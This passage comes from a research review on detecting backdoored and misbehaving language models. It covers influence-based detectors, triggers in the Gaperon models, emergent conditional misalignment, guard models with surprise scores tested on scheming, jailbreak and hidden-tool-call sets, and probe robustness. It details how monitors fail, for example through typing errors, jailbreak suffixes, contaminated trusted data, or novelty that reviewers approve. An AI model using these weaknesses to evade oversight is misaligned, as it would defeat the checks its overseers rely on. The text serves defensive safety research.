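$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_x,\ell_{x'}) \approx \nabla\ell_x^{\top}\,(\beta H_T+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{x'}$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the trusted loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. Take a model with one sharp weight and one flat weight. If the loss on trusted and normal inputs depends only on the sharp weight, and the loss on triggered inputs depends only on the flat one, the triggered loss has zero covariance with the trusted loss.

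Real models do not divide so neatly. Keenan and colleagues tested the idea on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. They measured how strongly each input's loss responded to changing the weights in each direction, starting with the sharpest. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the response for normal inputs, while triggered inputs required 1,605. Their theory predicts that detection will succeed when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. They caution that larger models may differ, and that the approximation assumes an invertible Hessian, which neural networks lack.

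Some backdoors use the same model components as normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A short Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary text in the same language. The two lists shared three to six heads. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of different heads on the two lists gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01.

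Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that flag unfamiliar activations may miss backdoors whose activations look familiar. The influence detector might also miss a triggered French answer if the answer depends on the same weights as trusted French text, but nobody has reported testing this.

However, the overlap is only part of the path. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the trigger's signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents language. Probes trained to identify the language still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers. A detector might find the backdoor in the middle layers even if the last steps look normal, but a probe for the expected feature would miss it.

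### Backdoors that nobody planted

The larger doubt is that planted backdoors may not resemble misbehavior that arises on its own. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research program on detecting backdoors, lists among its aims exploring how accurately current detectors find naturally occurring backdoors. It also warns that a detector might mistake a clean model with natural weaknesses for a backdoored one.

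*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to natural misbehavior. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. If developers mix good examples in with the bad ones, the model passes standard tests but may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

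Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when it was a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer in a code template.

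Nobody chose these triggers, and they can be hard to guess. Some instructions triggered misbehavior even though they meant the opposite of those used in training. The bad answers also vary in content and appear only some of the time, whereas Gemma's fully learned backdoors produced one fixed sentence in at least 97% of triggered cases. These models would be a more realistic test for influence and for the activation-based detectors.

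### Trusted examples, cost and a cheap first stage

The influence detector needs examples that the model handles in the normal way, and correct answers alone don't guarantee this. On one backdoored image classifier, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images and averaging by class, though it also used a separate sampling set. The language-model tests used 313 reference texts and 4,096 sampling texts.

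Contamination of the trusted set matters if it involves the mechanism the detector should find. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging by class, but only from 0.984 to 0.931 with plain averaging. The same share of pictures with a different trigger made almost no difference. An operator who unknowingly trusted some answers from a deceptive model would have the first kind of contamination.

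The detector is slow because it must compute the loss on every input under each altered version of the model. With 1,000 versions, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per text for Gemma 2B on one high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Llama 8B took 26 seconds. At 12 seconds each, a million exchanges would occupy one processor for about 139 days. In the image tests, 250 versions worked almost as well as 1,750, so the detector could become much faster if the same is true of language models.

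These times are also averages over a batch of 939 texts that shared the same altered weights. To check a single answer before a user saw it, a service would have to repeat the sampling or store the altered weights. Nobody has reported results for a language model with more than 8 billion parameters.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first screening inputs with an activation-based monitor that uses little compute and has a low threshold, then sending only the inputs it flags to the influence detector. If the monitor flagged 1% of a million exchanges, the influence detector would need about 33 hours instead of 139 days.

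The saving depends on the first stage catching the backdoor without passing on most normal prompts, which may not be possible for the complex trigger. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.554, would have to send about 86% of normal prompts to the second stage to catch 90% of the triggered ones. TED, with an AUROC of 0.761, would have to send about 61%. The second-stage detector would then have to examine most of the traffic for the trigger on which its advantage was greatest.

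## Adding surprise scores to a safety classifier

An operator can also add a surprise score to a safety classifier's score, hoping the surprise score will rise for harms missing from the classifier's training data. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested this combination on a benchmark they call MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

### Failures kept out of the training data

Developers usually train commercial guard models on a vast collection of known harms, so failures that are new to these models are hard to find. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. They took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write answers with a chosen level of harmful intent, and had another judge how harmful each answer actually was. They fine-tuned pretrained models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on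 these conversations to label them as safe or unsafe.

The seven test sets contain failures that the training set leaves out, such as jailbreaks, hidden tool calls and extreme flattery. To check that the failures were new, the researchers used a language model to search for each one in a sample of the training conversations. It flagged attempts to control the user in 7.8% of the sampled conversations, and each of the other six failures in less than 3%. Most of these matches seem to be errors by the language model. The failures are new only relative to this fine-tuning, since the pretraining data probably included descriptions of all of them.

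### Turning two scores into one

The researchers tested four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations. The first two, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, were fitted only to safe conversations. The third took the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models, which the researchers hoped would disagree about anything unfamiliar. For the fourth, an instruction-tuned model read a set of rules and rated its certainty about whether the conversation complied.

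The researchers added perplexity, distance or the certainty rating to the guard model's score with a weight $\lambda$:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ matters because distances typically lie between 50 and 100, while guard scores are much smaller. The chosen $\lambda$ was the largest that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so choosing it required no examples of the unfamiliar failures. The threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

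Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the combined threshold is 7. A conversation with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 95 scores 8.5, which raises an alarm. With a guard score of −6, the same distance gives only 3.5, which does not. Surprise can therefore change the result when the guard model is uncertain, but it has to be extreme to do so when the guard model is confidently wrong.

### Better recall, but most failures still missed

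The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
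| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding surprise scores raised average recall on the seven unfamiliar sets from 31% to 39%. The combined monitor still missed 61% of the unfamiliar failures on average, and more than 97% in three of the sets. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 39% before and 45% after, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version detects well.

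Adding perplexity to the classifier made hidden tool calls harder to detect. Tool calls follow a rigid format, so their text may be easy to predict, and low perplexity counts as evidence of safety in a weighted sum.

The ensemble averaged 37.1% over all eight sets, slightly worse than a single guard model, because its members gave nearly the same scores. The certainty rating averaged 10.3% alone and 41.2% with the guard. A related rating of how well the conversation complied with the rules reached 18.2% alone but caught nothing when the researchers built it on any of the other five pretrained models. They report perplexity and Mahalanobis distance only in combination with the guard, so it is unknown how much either would catch alone.

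Most of the benefit of Mahalanobis distance depended on safety training. It raised the eight-set mean by 6.0 percentage points when computed from the guard model's last-token activations, but by only 0.6 when computed from the same position in the pretrained model. The comparison used the test sets themselves, so this gap may be somewhat overstated. Perplexity is better evidence for a generic surprise score, because it added 4.3 points using a model trained only on safe conversations.

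The benefit also shrank at a stricter threshold. When the monitors could flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the guard had a mean recall of 33.7% and the full combination 35.5%. Because real attacks are rare, many operators would need a threshold at least this strict.

### Larger guards and broader training

The next table gives mean recall on the seven unfamiliar sets, calculated from the published results. The last column covers guard models that were also trained on six of the seven failures and tested on the one left out.

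| Pretrained model | Guard alone | With both surprise scores | Guard with broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The smallest Qwen guard with both surprise scores slightly outperformed the 32B guard, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The smaller guard needs a second small model to compute perplexity, but the two together are much smaller than the 32B model. Recall rose with size in the Qwen family, but in the Gemma family the guard with both scores did worse at 27B than at 9B, perhaps because Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size.

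Broader training helped more than surprise scores on all six models. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. Broader training was also unreliable. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised recall on scheming from 37% to 82%, but on insecure code only from 0% to 2%. Feng and colleagues did not report adding surprise scores to these better-trained guards, so it is unclear how much the scores would still help.

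### When a trained detector is unreliable

Surprise scores could be most useful where a trained detector is least reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* supports this idea with probes that separate true statements from false ones. The researchers altered statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance meant the model's activations separated true statements from false ones less well.

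Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on one collection of simple statements before the statements were altered. The more an alteration raised average perplexity, the more the AUROC fell. This pattern held for typing errors and for changes to punctuation and word order, even on questions that the model normally answered correctly. An operator could therefore treat high perplexity as a warning not to trust the probe.

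That warning would fail for translation, because translating the statements into French and Spanish hardly changed perplexity but damaged the separation between true and false more than the other changes did. The analysis also compares averages over altered datasets, so it does not show that perplexity can identify the individual statements a probe gets wrong. Length can cause a similar problem, since the production probes that Kramár and colleagues tested performed poorly on long inputs, which need not have high perplexity.

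Probes for malicious prompts are also sensitive to wording. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on 29 datasets to detect malicious prompts from the activations at the end of a user's message. About three ordinary typing errors per message reduced its recall from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. A typing error changed the activations sharply at that word, but most of the effect faded within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there recovered nearly all of the lost recall. Correcting the probe this way is better than flagging unusual messages, because more than 40% of real messages contain typing or grammatical errors.

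*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) directly tests using surprise to decide when to trust a probe. Its probes predict whether a model's answer is correct. The generic alternative is the probability the model gave its own answer. The hybrid method relies on the probe for familiar questions and shifts toward the answer's probability as the Mahalanobis distance from the training data grows. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking of unreliable answers and 0 is chance.

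| Test | Probe | Answer probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, familiar data | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Short answers, probe trained on a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers, familiar data | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

The hybrid kept the better of the two signals on short answers, but on long answers the probability was useless, and using it made the hybrid worse than the probe alone. So knowing that a probe is unreliable helps only if the operator has something better to use.

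Stacey and colleagues also found that probes retrained on each new dataset still worked, so the activations had kept the relevant information. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, even retrained probes got worse. The results may differ because Stacey and colleagues changed the task or dataset, while *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* distorted the wording. An operator could label new examples to fix failures caused by a new task or dataset, but perhaps not those caused by distorted wording. The operator could not tell from a high surprise score which kind of change had occurred.

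The two kinds of detector complement each other most clearly on jailbreaks that end in an improbable string of characters. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' benign prompts, MTK caught 97% of one set of jailbreaks on Llama 3 without the string, but less than 1% with it. The string also made the prompts easier to detect with a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text. On the original collection of such jailbreaks, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught every prompt on three of four models and 25% on the fourth.

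However, across all twelve kinds of jailbreak, the filter caught only 9% to 17% at that rate, while a linear probe caught 19% to 42%. Tehabsim and colleagues see perplexity as a supplement to internal detectors, not a replacement, though they did not test a combination. A weighted sum may not be the best way to combine them if MTK confidently treats the prompt as harmless. Letting either detector raise an alarm would avoid that problem, but two detectors that each flag 1% of benign prompts could together flag up to 2%.

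### Noticing an anomaly without naming it

Experiments on introspection offer a different kind of evidence for separating the detection of an anomaly from its identification. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what it is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept.

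*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces both abilities in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features push the model toward answering "no". An injected concept activates many features in the next few layers, and these suppress the "no" features, allowing the model to report an injection. Different concepts activate different early features, but these affect a common set of "no" features, so the model's general ability to detect injections depends on many specific signals.

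When the researchers restored the "no" features to their usual activity, the model noticed 10.1% of injections, down from 39.5%. To measure naming separately, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought. The model then named the concept correctly 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. Noticing therefore depended much more on these features than naming did, though the two were not fully separate.

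*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar difference in Qwen3-235B. At the best layer for each ability, the model detected 54% of injections but named only 14% correctly. "Apple" made up 75% of its wrong guesses, whatever the concept was. Mentioning the concept earlier in the conversation improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

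Some information about an injected concept may still reach the part of the model that detects it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's reports carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which concept was injected. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common.

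Lederman and Mahowald observed no false reports in 30 trials of Qwen without an injection, but the true rate could still be almost 10%. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) gives a more precise estimate for Gemma 3 27B, with three false reports in 972 trials in tests that included images. Injection can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to other questions. In 29% of its coherent answers in one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands.

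These experiments show that a network can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. They provide weaker support for the design that Feng and colleagues tested. Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance do not use the mechanism found in Gemma, and an artificial vector may be easier to detect than misbehavior that a model learned in training. The questions in the introspection experiments also concerned a specific kind of disturbance, and the experiments did not test whether the same mechanism would detect deception or insecure code.

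### Reviewing harmless novelty

Adding a surprise score creates more work for whoever reviews the alarms. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations, and 1% of them are in a language that the safe training data did not include. At the rates measured for Swahili, the guard with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 9,800 of these 10,000 conversations. It would also flag about 9,900 of the remaining 990,000, so the new language would nearly double the number of false alarms. With perplexity instead, the guard would flag about 1,100 of the conversations in the new language.

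Ordinary changes in traffic can have a similar effect. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, then applied them to real users' benign prompts. MTK flagged 12% to 27% of these prompts, depending on the model, and the perplexity filter flagged 12% to 17%. Operators should therefore set thresholds using recent traffic from their own service.

Feng and colleagues suggest that developers review unfamiliar conversations and add the harmless ones to the detector's safe examples. Adding 20 Swahili conversations reduced the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering mean recall on the unsafe test sets.

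A simplified calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Let $D$ be the Mahalanobis distance between the average Swahili conversation and the original safe average. If Swahili conversations make up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the updated safe set, they increase its variance in their own direction, and the distance becomes approximately

$$D_{\text{new}} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon D^2}}$$

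If the safe set has 40,000 conversations and 20 are in Swahili, $\varepsilon$ is 1/2,000. A distance of 200 then falls to about 44, and no distance in that direction can exceed about 45.

The update also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so catching them depends more on the guard model. Because Feng and colleagues tested only harmless Swahili conversations, their results do not show whether the guard model would catch harmful ones.

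*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject a model's wrong outputs, not by whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, an alarm about a correct answer in Swahili is an error even though the input is unfamiliar. A reviewer has to tell such false alarms from real ones, which requires understanding both the language and the possible harm. The reviewer could be a person or a stronger language model. If the reviewer wrongly approved 20 harmful conversations of a new kind, later ones would also get low surprise scores.
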